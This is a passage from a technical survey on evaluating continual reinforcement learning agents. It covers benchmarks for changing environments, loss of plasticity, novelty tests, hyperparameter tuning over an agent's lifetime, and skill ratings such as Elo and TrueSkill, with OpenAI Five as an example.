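*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) builds similar sequences from the video game Doom, where the agent sees only a first-person view. The goals can conflict, since one task rewards hunting enemies and another rewards hiding from them. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an agent trained fully on that task alone. On the main sequence of eight tasks, PackNet averaged 0.82, and ClonEx-SAC, which stores some examples from earlier tasks and imitates them, averaged 0.89. On a harder version of the same eight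 tasks, the best method reached only 0.20. *COOM* leaves the last task out of average forgetting because no task follows it. The vacuum cleaner's average is 0.30 by this rule and 0.20 by Continual World's, so forgetting scores from different benchmarks may not be comparable.

Newer sequences use more realistic robots or test language-model agents. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) models some of its robot-arm tasks on Continual World and adds a wheeled robot that follows lines and pushes objects. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) introduces ReScopeBench, which gives an agent a stream of 16, 24 or 32 tasks to do with software tools. One to three times per stream, the benchmark changes a rule, the location of a resource, who has permission to do what, what is available, which tools can complete an operation, or several of these at once. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) changes the tools themselves but preserves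 what the agent can achieve with them, so the agent can't fail after the change because a task has become impossible.

### Loss of plasticity

Poor results late in a sequence can come from forgetting or from loss of plasticity. An agent that forgets can no longer do old tasks but may still learn new ones as well as before, whereas loss of plasticity makes an agent worse at learning. In the matrix, forgetting appears as a drop in scores down a column. Loss of plasticity appears along the diagonal, when an agent trains on a task again and finishes with a lower score than it did the first time.

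Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent keeps its ability to learn as its task changes. They used Switching ALE, a version of the standard Atari benchmark in which a single agent plays one game for 20 million frames, moves on to the next without a reset, and eventually returns to the first. The agent was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that plays individual Atari games well. In most games of a five-game cycle, it learned more slowly and finished with a worse policy on each visit, and in some it eventually stopped improving.

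Forgetting alone can't explain this. An agent that forgot everything between visits but could still learn would repeat its first-visit learning curve each time. Abbas and colleagues used that curve as their baseline, and Rainbow fell below it. They averaged only five runs because each took over a month, and they present the results as a demonstration that such failures can happen. When they switched between modes of a single game, they found clear loss of plasticity in Breakout but not in Freeway or Space Invaders. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and surpassed its earlier scores.

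The best-known experiment is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, has to run forwards, and the friction between its feet and the floor changes every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Retuning its optimiser, the procedure that updates the network, only delayed the decline. Adding a penalty on large parameters largely preserved PPO's ability to adapt, with or without continual backpropagation, one of the remedies later tried in AgarCL.

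They also ran the ant for 50 million steps with constant friction. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The collapse therefore does not require changes in friction. An agent's data also change as its behaviour changes, and this alone may be enough to degrade the network.

Later studies differ on how general plasticity loss is and what causes it. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it throughout their experiments with agents that, like PPO, learn only from their current policy's experience. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some were worse than doing nothing. But Tomilin and colleagues saw no decline when they ran SAC through a sequence of Doom tasks ten times. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*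 (2025) reuses the ant and proposes a cause inside the network, spectral collapse.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point to something simpler. For the ant, PPO's network outputs an average action μ, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ so that it explores. PPO also learns σ, and tends to shrink it. For an action a = μ + σξ, where ξ is standard normal noise,

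ln π(a) = −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) + terms without μ

The slope of this with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ² = ξ/σ, and the curvature is −1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, slopes become ten times as large and curvature a hundred times as large, so an update that was safe before can overshoot badly. Under mild assumptions, Grieco and colleagues proved lower bounds with the same powers of σ for PPO's full objective. They also measured roughly these rates on a simulated robot arm.

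They then repeated the ant experiment with 100 seeds and found that σ collapsed in the runs where reward collapsed. When they forced plain PPO to follow the σ schedule from a successful run with the penalty on large parameters, it performed about as well as that run. They also tested the final policies with the noise switched off, as operators often do in real use. Continual backpropagation scored 20 per cent lower than the penalty alone in this test, although it had done better in the original comparison, which was made with the noise on.

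Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ can fully explain why the remedies work. That is convincing for the ant, but σ can't be the whole explanation of lost plasticity. Rainbow has no σ because it chooses from a fixed list of joystick actions, and Dohare and colleagues also found lost plasticity in image classifiers, which don't take actions.

### Unannounced novelties

Most of these sequences provide task labels or clear boundaries between tasks. A novelty test provides neither, so the agent also has to detect that something has changed. In the Monopoly games of DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), for example, agents could detect altered dice only from the rolls.

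*NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues (2021), presents a test environment that DARPA also partly funded. In its simplest task, an agent on a grid collects three sticks and three strings and makes a bow at a crafting table. The tester can add an object such as a fence, change an object's properties, or change what an action does. Each change may help the agent, hinder it or be irrelevant.

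One of the agents tested was a planner, which starts with a description of the rules. It played ten episodes, and the environment changed in the sixth. The planner detected every novelty and completed every task, though fences around objects raised its costs by 16 to 82 per cent, depending on the task. But an agent that raised an alarm in every episode would also get a perfect detection rate, so precision matters here too.

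The other agent used PPO and made the bow in 92 per cent of its test episodes before any change. Goel and colleagues let it train for about another 2 million steps under each of three changes. After they shuffled the effects of its actions, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across ten trials. Eight perfect trials and two complete failures would give exactly these figures, and they found that some shuffles had left most actions unchanged. When they made the surrounding wall deadly, the agent's success rate fell to zero and stayed there.

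The third change, which was meant to help the agent, made each object it broke yield two items instead of one. The agent's reward went up, but its success rate fell to 29 per cent, so a tester who plotted only reward would have wrongly concluded that it had adapted. The training reward included 10 points for collecting an ingredient and 50 for the finished bow, and Goel and colleagues suspect that the agent was hoarding ingredients.

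Other researchers have made such tests easier to build. NovGrid, which Balloch and colleagues released in 2022, can add novelties to any environment in the grid-world collection MiniGrid. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, set out a procedure in four phases. The agent trains until its performance is steady, the tester introduces the change, the agent gets time to adapt, and the tester measures it again. The immediate impact is

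impact = success rate before − success rate immediately after

They also record the time to adapt (a form of recovery time), the success rate after adaptation, and how much longer or shorter the agent's solutions have become.

In the main task, the agent makes a pogo stick. The experiment compared PPO, which simply kept training, with a hybrid that follows a plan and uses PPO only when a step of the plan fails. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

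| Change | Impact, hybrid | Impact, PPO | Steps to adapt, hybrid | Steps to adapt, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees now need an axe | 0.69 | 1.00 | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Trader must be one square away | 0.50 | 0.94 | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the trees | 0.41 | 1.00 | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| Crafting table is on fire | 1.00 | 1.00 | 252,000 | 127,200 |

In Goel and colleagues' results, the hybrid adapted faster than PPO to three of the four novelties, and ten times faster to the fences. PPO adapted about twice as fast when the table was on fire, although they write that the hybrid was faster for every novelty. Both agents eventually succeeded in at least 92 per cent of episodes.

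A fifth change put a chest with all the ingredients in the room. The hybrid did not detect the change, because no step of its plan had failed. Its success rate stayed perfect, so a test that measures only drops in performance would not have revealed the missed shortcut. Goel and colleagues define novelty relative to the agent, so they do not count the chest as a novelty for the hybrid. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, for which the height of a lamp is new but useless information. The definition is reasonable for the lamp, but it also means that an agent is not faulted for missing something useful, such as the chest.

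### Knowing that the world changed and knowing how

An agent can detect a change without having learned how to respond to it. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Bektas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose training videos contained no rain. An anomaly detector can easily flag the wet road as unfamiliar, but it can't predict how much longer braking will take.

NS-Gym makes the environments in Gymnasium, a widely used collection, change over time and lets the tester decide how much to tell the agent about the changes. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in its intended direction with a certain probability. When the tester lowers that probability, they can tell the agent nothing, tell it that something has changed, or also tell it the size of the change. The tester can also give the agent an updated model of the environment for planning.

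Running the same agent at each level separates its ability to detect a change from its ability to learn the new rule. Suppose the agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time with no message, 55 per cent when told only that the ice has changed, and 85 per cent when also told the new probability. Poor detection then accounts for 15 points of the 45-point loss and not knowing the new rule for the other 30, so better detection alone would recover at most a third of the loss.

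Keplinger and colleagues don't make this full comparison in their published experiments, because the agents they notified could generally also plan with up-to-date information. When the task was to balance a steadily heavier pole on a cart, a standard planning method called Monte Carlo tree search averaged a reward of 149 without notification and 703 with it. On a slippery bridge, however, AlphaZero, which combines planning with a trained network, scored a perfect 1.00 without notification and 0.60 with it.

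### Changing populations

The software collection free-range-zoo simulates teams whose members can come and go, and the MOASEI competition uses it to compare agents. The organisers distinguish agent openness, where agents enter or leave, task openness, where tasks appear or disappear, and frame openness, where the agents' own abilities change. In the wildfire track, for instance, firefighters leave when they run out of suppressant, and new fires start.

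Eleven teams registered for the first MOASEI competition, and four submitted entries. Patino, Redder and colleagues (2025), in *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025*, ran each policy 256 times on configurations the teams had not seen. The two best wildfire entries used neural networks, but their rewards did not differ significantly from those of a simple rule that always fights the smallest fire.

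The second competition received only one entry, a ride-sharing planner that works out new routes whenever a passenger appears. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) reports that it delivered an average of 13.6 passengers per episode. The best simple greedy rule delivered 15.4, and its passengers spent about a third as long in the car. With so few entries, the competitions provide little evidence about which methods cope best with changing teams. They do show that a fixed rule that learns nothing can manage an environment full of arrivals and departures.

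### Why variation between episodes is not enough

The same problem affects domain randomisation, a common technique in which the simulator draws new conditions for every episode. A designer might give the vacuum cleaner a different floor friction in each episode so that its policy doesn't depend on one exact value. This is a good way to train a robust policy, and Continual World moves objects to random places in each episode for that reason.

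Redrawing conditions such as friction at the start of each episode doesn't test whether an agent can keep adapting over its life. Each draw is independent and comes from the same distribution, so what the agent learned about the friction in one episode is useless in the next. The series of episodes is therefore stationary, and some fixed policy is optimal for it. That policy may use memory to work out the friction during an episode, which is a form of adaptation, but it starts over at each reset, so the agent never has to give up a belief that used to be true.

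A small change in design makes the ant experiment a different test. Its friction also comes from a fixed range, 0.02 to 2.00, but each value lasts for 2 million steps, or at least 2,000 episodes. The agent has time to settle into one way of walking before the friction changes and gives it a reason to abandon that way.

An agent may not need to adapt even when its environment changes partway through its lifetime. If a cautious policy cleans wood and carpet equally well, a robot vacuum cleaner can pass the test without detecting that someone has laid a carpet. Testers can check for this by running the best fixed policy they can find through the same changes. If that policy scores nearly as well as the agents that learn, the test is measuring robustness rather than adaptation.

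### Planned changes and real ones

Most of the changes in these tests are abrupt. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that Continual World can't test gradual drift, and the novelties in NovelGridworlds stay the same after they are introduced. NS-Gym can change conditions slightly at every step, but this is less common. The agent also doesn't cause most of the changes. The friction under the ant changes on schedule regardless of how it walks, whereas a recommendation system changes its users' tastes through its own suggestions. An agent could do well in all of these tests and still handle that kind of feedback badly.

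A more basic limitation is that the designer has to think of the changes first. All the novelties in a grid world are rearrangements of objects, recipes and actions, and an agent that copes with fences and axes may not cope with a new regulation. Once the list of changes is public, it becomes a fixed benchmark that developers can prepare for. A designer who knows that the crafting table may catch fire can give the agent a routine for fetching water, and the agent's quick recovery would then be evaluation overfitting. Testers can slow this down by keeping some configurations secret, as MOASEI does, or by generating new combinations of changes, but these still come from the same family, as CoinRun's levels do.

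Supporters of controlled tests can reply that they, like regression tests, are mainly for finding causes. Abbas and colleagues could separate loss of plasticity from forgetting because they knew how the same agent had learned the same game the first time. Grieco and colleagues could replay one run's σ in another. Neither is possible with a robot in someone's flat, where the floor, the furniture and the robot's own parameters all change together.

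The reply is strong for diagnosis, but it doesn't make a score on planned changes a better predictor of performance under unplanned ones. If Dohare and colleagues had only seen records of an ant on floors with changing friction, they would have had good reason to blame the changes for PPO's collapse. Because they could hold the friction constant, they found that PPO collapses even without those changes.

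## Hyperparameter tuning and the length of an agent's life

In a controlled test, the tester knows in advance what will change and when. Some of this knowledge can reach the agent through its hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before learning starts. These include how much the agent adjusts its network at each step (the learning rate), how often it explores, and how many past experiences it stores for reuse (the buffer size). In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) count more than 14 hyperparameters in DQN, one of the simplest agents with a neural network, and argue that choosing them amounts to choosing an algorithm. Some settings make DQN learn very slowly and ignore noise, while others make it follow every recent change.

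Designers usually choose hyperparameters by trial and error on the same test they use for evaluation. For Atari games, they run the agent with each setting for 200 million frames, keep the best setting, and report how well it does over 200 million frames. This is called lifetime tuning, and most research on continual learning uses it too.

### How tuning reveals the future

Suppose the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner simulates a year in which someone lays a carpet in July. The designer runs 100 hyperparameter settings through the whole year and keeps the best, which suits a floor that changes once, halfway through. A real owner can't replay the year to find the best setting. Retesting the chosen setting with new random seeds corrects for luck, but it doesn't show how well the setting works when the floor changes at a different time.

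Even a single hyperparameter can give a lot away. Suppose an agent estimates the average reward of an action by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new reward. The true average jumps by 1 every L steps, and each reward also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate has time to settle between jumps, its mean squared error is

error = α/(2−α) + 1/(Lα(2−α))

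The term α/(2−α) comes from noise and grows with α. The other term comes from the delay in catching up after a jump, and it shrinks as α grows. Their sum is smallest when α is about 1/√L, which is 0.1 for a jump every 100 steps and 0.01 for a jump every 10,000. A designer who picks the best α over the full run is in effect building information about how often the environment will change into the agent.

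Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, also object that lifetime tuning can leak information that an agent with only one life could not have. Lifetime tuning is still legitimate for measuring the best an algorithm can do with ideal settings, and it is reasonable if the designer has an accurate simulator of everything the agent will encounter.

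Settings that work on one task may fail on the next. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2025 paper on cars that learn to park, gives an example. Its PPO agent needed tuning to master perpendicular parking. The same settings worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, even with a reward adapted to that task. The agent needed different learning rates, a larger buffer, larger batches of data and longer training. A designer who had tuned on all three tasks from the start would have reported success on all three.

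### The k-percent procedure

Mesbahi and colleagues propose letting designers tune only on the beginning of an agent's life:

1. Fix the length of the life, n steps, and the percentage k, and list the settings to try.
2. Run the agent with every setting for the first kn/100 steps, using several seeds.
3. Choose the setting that did best in this period.
4. Start again with that setting, run the agent for all n steps several times, and change nothing along the way.

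The full runs should use seeds that played no part in the choice.

Let J_m(h) be the expected total reward over the first m steps with hyperparameter setting h, and let n be the number of steps in the agent's lifetime. In lifetime tuning, the experimenter reports the largest J_n(h) of any setting. In k-percent tuning, the experimenter finds the setting h_k with the largest J_m(h) for m = kn/100, and reports J_n(h_k). Apart from sampling error, this score can't be higher than the lifetime-tuned score, because h_k is also one of the settings compared in lifetime tuning. The gap between the two scores measures how much the algorithm benefits from being tuned on its whole lifetime rather than on the first k percent.

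Total reward is one way to choose the best setting. Mesbahi and colleagues also tried using reward in the last tenth of the tuning period, and a cautious rule called best-worst, which picks the setting whose worst seed scored highest.

### Standard agents after a short tuning period

They tested DQN and SAC in four environments.

| Environment | Algorithm | Full life (steps) | Tuning period (steps) | Conditions met in tuning |
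|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary Catch | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Continuing Cart-pole | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | All (nothing changes) |
| Walking, then running | SAC | 1 million | 10,000, after 10,000 random steps | Walking only |
| Jelly Bean World | DQN | 1.5 million | 300,000 | Both reward rules, once each |

In Catch, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a 10-by-5 board. It gets +1 for each falling ball it catches and −1 for each one it misses. Every 10,000 steps, two randomly chosen entries in its observation swap places, so it has to relearn part of what it sees. A random agent catches a fifth of the balls. With one-percent tuning, DQN's performance collapsed after the tuning period whichever rule had picked the hyperparameter setting, although the best-worst rule did better than the others.

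In Cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If the pole tips more than 24 degrees, the simulator sets it up again and the agent carries on. DQN failed here too, and the choice of rule made little difference.

Jelly Bean World is an endless grid of coloured items. The agent sees an 11-by-11 patch of it. Some items are always worth 0.1. Others alternate between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, so the agent must learn to avoid what it used to collect. Mesbahi and colleagues set k to 20 so that the tuning period would include each reward rule once. The tuned DQN at first did better than one with default settings, but it did worse over its whole life.

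SAC controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk for the first half of its life and run for the second. After one-percent tuning on walking, SAC learned to walk faster than it did with default settings, but its performance dropped when the task changed, and it learned almost nothing about running. The length of tuning may not be the only reason. The default agent stored up to a million experiences, while the largest buffer on the tuning list held 10,000. Even longer tuning could not have found the default setting, so this is weaker evidence than the Catch experiment, where the list included the lifetime-tuned settings.

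Short tuning consistently led to higher learning rates. In Catch, the learning rate was 0.001 after short tuning and 0.0001 after lifetime tuning. In Jelly Bean World, short tuning also gave DQN a rate of 0.001 instead of the default 0.0001, and it gave SAC 0.001 instead of 0.0003. Short tuning usually led to less exploration as well. In Cart-pole, the agent explored on 1 per cent of its steps after short tuning, compared with 10 per cent after lifetime tuning.

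For example, suppose the true average reward stays constant and the running estimate starts out wrong by 1. After 20 rewards, the mean squared error is about 0.07 with α = 0.1 and 0.67 with α = 0.01. After 1,000 rewards, it is about 0.05 with α = 0.1 and 0.005 with α = 0.01. Tuning on a short test would therefore select the larger α and tuning on a long test the smaller one, each by about a factor of ten, even though the environment never changes.

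### Failure in a world that stays the same

Cart-pole's physics and reward stay the same throughout, so DQN's decline there must come at least partly from the learner's own long-run instability, not from a failure to adapt to new rules. The same is true of the simulated ant's collapse on a floor with constant friction. One possible cause is that an agent that balances well sees almost nothing but upright poles, and further updates on such narrow data make its value estimates less accurate for other states.

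This makes the result in Catch harder to interpret. The tuning period contained ten swaps of the same kind as all the later ones, so the chosen setting had already worked well on that kind of change. But the tuning period was too short to show how the agent would perform over 10 million steps. Running the same agent for equally long without any swaps would separate the two explanations. The switch from walking to running is a clearer test of adaptation, since the agent's tuning included no running.

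An operator may not care why an agent collapsed, because the agent is useless either way. But a researcher needs to know the cause, since a remedy for instability may not help an agent that detects changes too late.

### Methods that held up

Mesbahi and colleagues repeated the experiments with several remedies for loss of plasticity:

- L2 regularisation penalises large parameters.
- W0 regularisation penalises parameters for moving away from their starting values.
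- CReLU gives each unit two outputs, one for positive and one for negative inputs, so that half of them are always active.
- Layer normalisation rescales the signals within each layer of the network.
- PT-DQN splits the agent's estimates between a network that learns quickly and one that slowly accumulates lasting knowledge.

Under one-percent tuning in Catch, all the remedies did well except layer normalisation, which failed under two of the three selection rules. In Cart-pole, layer normalisation was the most reliable, while agents with L2 or W0 regularisation still declined steadily. In Jelly Bean World, W0 regularisation helped most, CReLU collapsed after the third change of reward, and layer normalisation was at times worse than plain DQN. When the task switched from walking to running, W0 regularisation made SAC worse. CReLU was the best single remedy there, and it worked better still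 when combined with weight normalisation, which handles the size and direction of the parameters separately.

PT-DQN helped in all three DQN environments, but the experiments do not identify a remedy that works everywhere. They do show that an agent can pass a test as strict as one-percent tuning.

The final version of this work, the position paper *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), reports that all the algorithms succeed equally well under lifetime tuning, while the recent continual-learning algorithms outperform the standard ones under limited tuning. This is a more serious problem than inflated scores. If lifetime tuning raised every score by the same amount, researchers could still use it to rank algorithms. But if it lets a fragile algorithm score as well as a robust one, it hides the difference that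 a test of continual learning is meant to reveal. The paper offers this as an explanation for the field's mixed progress.

### Tuning for a game with no natural end

Mohamed and colleagues had to tune agents for AgarCL, a game of growing cells that could go on forever, and they ask how long the tuning runs should be. Tuning on short runs risks selecting settings that suit only short runs. They note that in Atari games, good settings for short runs often differ substantially from good settings for runs of 200 million frames. Tuning on runs as long as their own experiment would have favoured settings suited to that length, which they had chosen only because an experiment has to stop somewhere.

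They therefore borrowed settings from one of AgarCL's mini-games, in which the agent collects randomly scattered pellets without restarts. In the mini-games, they tuned each algorithm using three seeds and 20-million-frame runs, then tested the chosen setting in ten new trials. They describe borrowing the settings as a pragmatic decision and leave the general question open.

Tuning hyperparameters in the mini-game avoids fitting them to an agent's whole lifetime in the full game, but it makes failure there harder to interpret. The mini-game is easier because it has no opponents or viruses and its cells don't lose mass. The algorithms may have failed in the full game partly because their hyperparameters were chosen for the easier one.

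### Is k arbitrary?

Mesbahi and colleagues give only loose guidance on k. They say the tuning period should be long enough for the agent to become fairly good and to meet some of the changes, but not all of them. They set k to 1 per cent in three environments and 20 per cent in the other, and the choice can change how methods rank. In Jelly Bean World, layer normalisation did fairly well with k = 1 and badly with k = 20, while CReLU improved with more tuning. A researcher who chose k after seeing the results could therefore favour either method.

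The percentage also depends on how long the experimenter decides to run the agent. Tuning for 100,000 steps gives k = 1 if the agent then runs for 10 million steps and k = 10 if it runs for a million. Deriving k from the intended use would be better. If a manufacturer can test a vacuum cleaner for two weeks and expects it to work for five years, k is about 0.8. If researchers have no particular use in mind, they can report results for several values of k, as Mesbahi and colleagues did for DQN with eight values from 1 to 100. DQN generally performed better in Catch and Cart-pole as k grew.

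More tuning does not always help, because the choice of setting is noisy. Mesbahi (2024), in a master's thesis with the same title as the original paper, describes a CReLU agent in Cart-pole that did better over its life with k = 5 than with k = 10. Within the 10-per-cent period, the setting chosen with k = 10 kept the pole up 99.42 per cent of the time, and the one chosen with k = 5 kept it up 99.26 per cent of the time. Tuning with k = 10 therefore picked the worse setting because of a 0.16-point difference. Mesbahi suggests using more seeds, or a rule that accounts for variation between seeds.

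A sensible designer who knows that an agent will run a hundred times longer than the test would not just pick the fastest learner, and might lower the agent's learning rate. A k-percent score therefore measures an algorithm together with a rather naive rule for choosing its settings, and some of the agents that failed could succeed under a better rule.

In another respect, the procedure allows too much tuning, because k limits the length of each trial but not the number of trials. Mesbahi and colleagues list hyperparameter values for DQN in Catch that make 960 combinations. Running each with ten seeds for 100,000 steps takes 960 million steps, or 96 full lives. Someone with a single machine and only 100,000 steps for all the tuning could run each combination for about 104 steps.

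Tang and Zhang, in *Ignoring Hyperparameter Tuning Costs Misleads the Development of Efficient RL Algorithms*, argue that benchmarks should account for tuning. They prove a lower bound showing that tuning m hyperparameters in reinforcement learning can multiply the experience required, or the regret, by a factor exponential in m. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the overhead grows only in proportion to m. Under their accounting, an algorithm with two sensitive hyperparameters could score higher than one with ten, even if the second performs slightly better after tuning.

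### Other ways to choose settings

Researchers in supervised continual learning encountered this problem earlier. *A continual learning survey* (2019) warned that tuning with data from other tasks gives overoptimistic results, and proposed choosing hyperparameters anew for each task, using only that task's data. The method first trains a copy of the network on the new task, without protecting old knowledge, to see how well it can do. The method then trains the network with strong protection for old knowledge and relaxes that protection until performance on the new task comes within a set margin of the copy's.

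Some evidence also suggests that short tuning can be good enough. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of choosing settings for image classifiers that learn new categories in stages. Tuning on the first task alone did about as well as tuning on the whole sequence. With ten tasks and 20 settings, it takes roughly 30 single-task training runs instead of 200. Lee and colleagues conclude that the popular benchmarks are not demanding enough to reveal differences between the methods. Their result also may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because an agent's settings affect which experiences it collects, whereas a classifier receives the same images whatever its learning rate.

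Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tune hyperparameters on one sequence of tasks and test on another, built from a different dataset but with the same number of tasks. In over 8,000 experiments with image classifiers, most leading algorithms failed to reproduce their reported performance. Designers of agents could similarly tune on one series of changes and test on a different series of the same length. They would not need to choose k, and they could see how an agent's performance changes over a full lifetime without seeing the changes used in the test. They would still know the length of the test and roughly how often changes occur in it.

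Meinert and colleagues propose a benchmark with a similar compromise. Designers would know the run's duration and configuration beforehand but not the evaluation seeds, so they could prepare for its length but not for its particular events.

Mesbahi's thesis and the parking study both call for agents that adjust their own settings while they run. Such agents would leave the designer little opportunity to tune on the future, but someone would still have to choose how they adjust. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* tested methods for training neural networks that need no learning rate from the designer. These methods performed poorly when their remaining settings were left at the default values from the literature. They did much better after a search for one configuration that suited every task in the benchmark, but still fell slightly short of NadamW, an ordinary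 method tuned with a similar search.

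## Keeping scores comparable across versions, opponents and tasks

Suppose a game-playing agent wins 60 per cent of its games in March and 70 per cent in September. If the publisher changed the rules between the tests, or the strongest opponents left, the agent may not have improved. To find out, an evaluator needs something that was the same both times, such as an old copy of the game, an old opponent, a set of tasks or the level of human players.

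### Skill ratings

Arpad Elo's rating system for chess turns wins and losses into one number per player. If players i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted chance that i beats j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^{(r_j − r_i)/400})

After the game, player i's new rating is

r_i + K(S − P)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and Elo's original updates used a K of 16 or 32. If a player rated 1,600 meets one rated 1,400, P is 0.76. With K = 32, the favourite gains 7.7 points for a win and loses 24.3 for a defeat, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

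Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. If all the players in a closed pool improve equally, their ratings stay the same. Self-play win rates have the same weakness when used as a training signal. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping reference agents, which are old agents that no longer learn and whose ratings are fixed. If a new agent's rating then rises, it has become better at beating the same opponents.

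The TrueSkill rating system stores an estimate of each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A surprising result therefore changes a newcomer's rating much more than an established player's.

### OpenAI Five and a game that kept changing

OpenAI used TrueSkill to rate OpenAI Five, its agent for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. While the agent trained for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019, the game's publisher, Valve, released updates that added items and abilities and changed the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team continued training and scoring the agent through these changes.

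Restarting training after each change would have been far too expensive, so the team transferred the trained network to the changed code more than twenty times, a process they called surgery. If a change only made the network larger, they could preserve its behaviour exactly by giving the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so that the units had no effect until further training. If the game had changed, they could preserve the agent's behaviour only approximately. One transfer, to version 7.21d of the game, came eight days before the match against the world champions.

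The evaluation system tracked progress using a pool of 83 reference agents. An agent that played at random had a rating of 0, a hand-written program that could beat beginners had about 105, and the version that beat the world champions had 254. A gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80 per cent win rate. The highest and lowest ratings are about 30 such gaps apart, so games between those two agents could not be used to measure the size of the difference. The system therefore tried to match each new version only with reference agents within 10 points of it, where its expected win rate was between 15 and 85 per cent. It recorded the new version's rating after 750 games. The reference agents' ratings stayed fixed throughout.

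The game changed while the ratings stayed fixed. The team updated the old agents' code to run on the newest version of Dota 2, but those agents had never trained on it. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated the ratings of newer agents. Suppose two agents are equally good, each on the version it trained on, but the older one wins only 20 per cent of their games on the new version. The newer agent will appear to be 8.3 points stronger, although its only advantage is familiarity with the update. Berner and colleagues believe this effect contributed to a bend in their published curve of skill against training, at about the time of a major update and the addition of a new action.

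The inflated rating still fairly shows which agent plays the current version better, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent learned between two dates. It mixes skill that would carry over to another version with skill that the next update may make useless.

### What open play revealed

Human teams practise on each new version, so they aren't handicapped as old agents are. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost four of five games against Team Secret, Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends. From October onwards it won all 12 listed games against strong teams, including two against the world champions, OG, in April 2019. The agent clearly improved, but the opponents and some rules varied between matches, so these results can't be placed on a single scale. Throughout, it played a reduced game with at most 17 of the 117 characters.

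The victory over OG was also a very small sample of only two games, and an agent with an even chance in each would win both a quarter of the time. A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days to find out whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. The agent won 99.4 per cent of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

In 3,140 of the agent's 7,215 wins, the human players abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Berner and colleagues counted these games as wins because people often leave when they are losing, though a few may have left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent.

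In the trial, an agent with a perfect record against the world champions lost to members of the public. The rating could not have revealed that this was possible, because most of the reference agents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five and probably shared many of its weaknesses. Thirteen of the 42 losses were to teams that had already beaten OpenAI Five at least once. The totals don't show whether those teams had found a weakness or were simply strong teams that played many games.

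A high win rate against people is also a poor measure of how much better an agent could be. After the trial, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, using only the final version of the game and code. Training took two months, and the new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. A public trial would hardly have distinguished the two, since OpenAI Five already won almost every game against people.

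### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

A single rating assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that every strategy in rock-paper-scissors gets the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning for every pairing, although the winner of each is certain.

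The same thing can happen in a real game. Ratings were fitted to results from seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another program, Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle, with each favoured to beat the next. The table gives the chance that the first program in each pair wins.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
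| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen v. AlphaGo with value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An evaluator can check for this problem by multiplying odds. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, Elo can fit the results only if A beats C at 6 to 1.

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed as a remedy, gives each player a pair of coordinates (x, y) as well as a rating. On a scale where a difference of d means a win probability of 1/(1 + e^{−d}), it predicts the result from

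d = r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j

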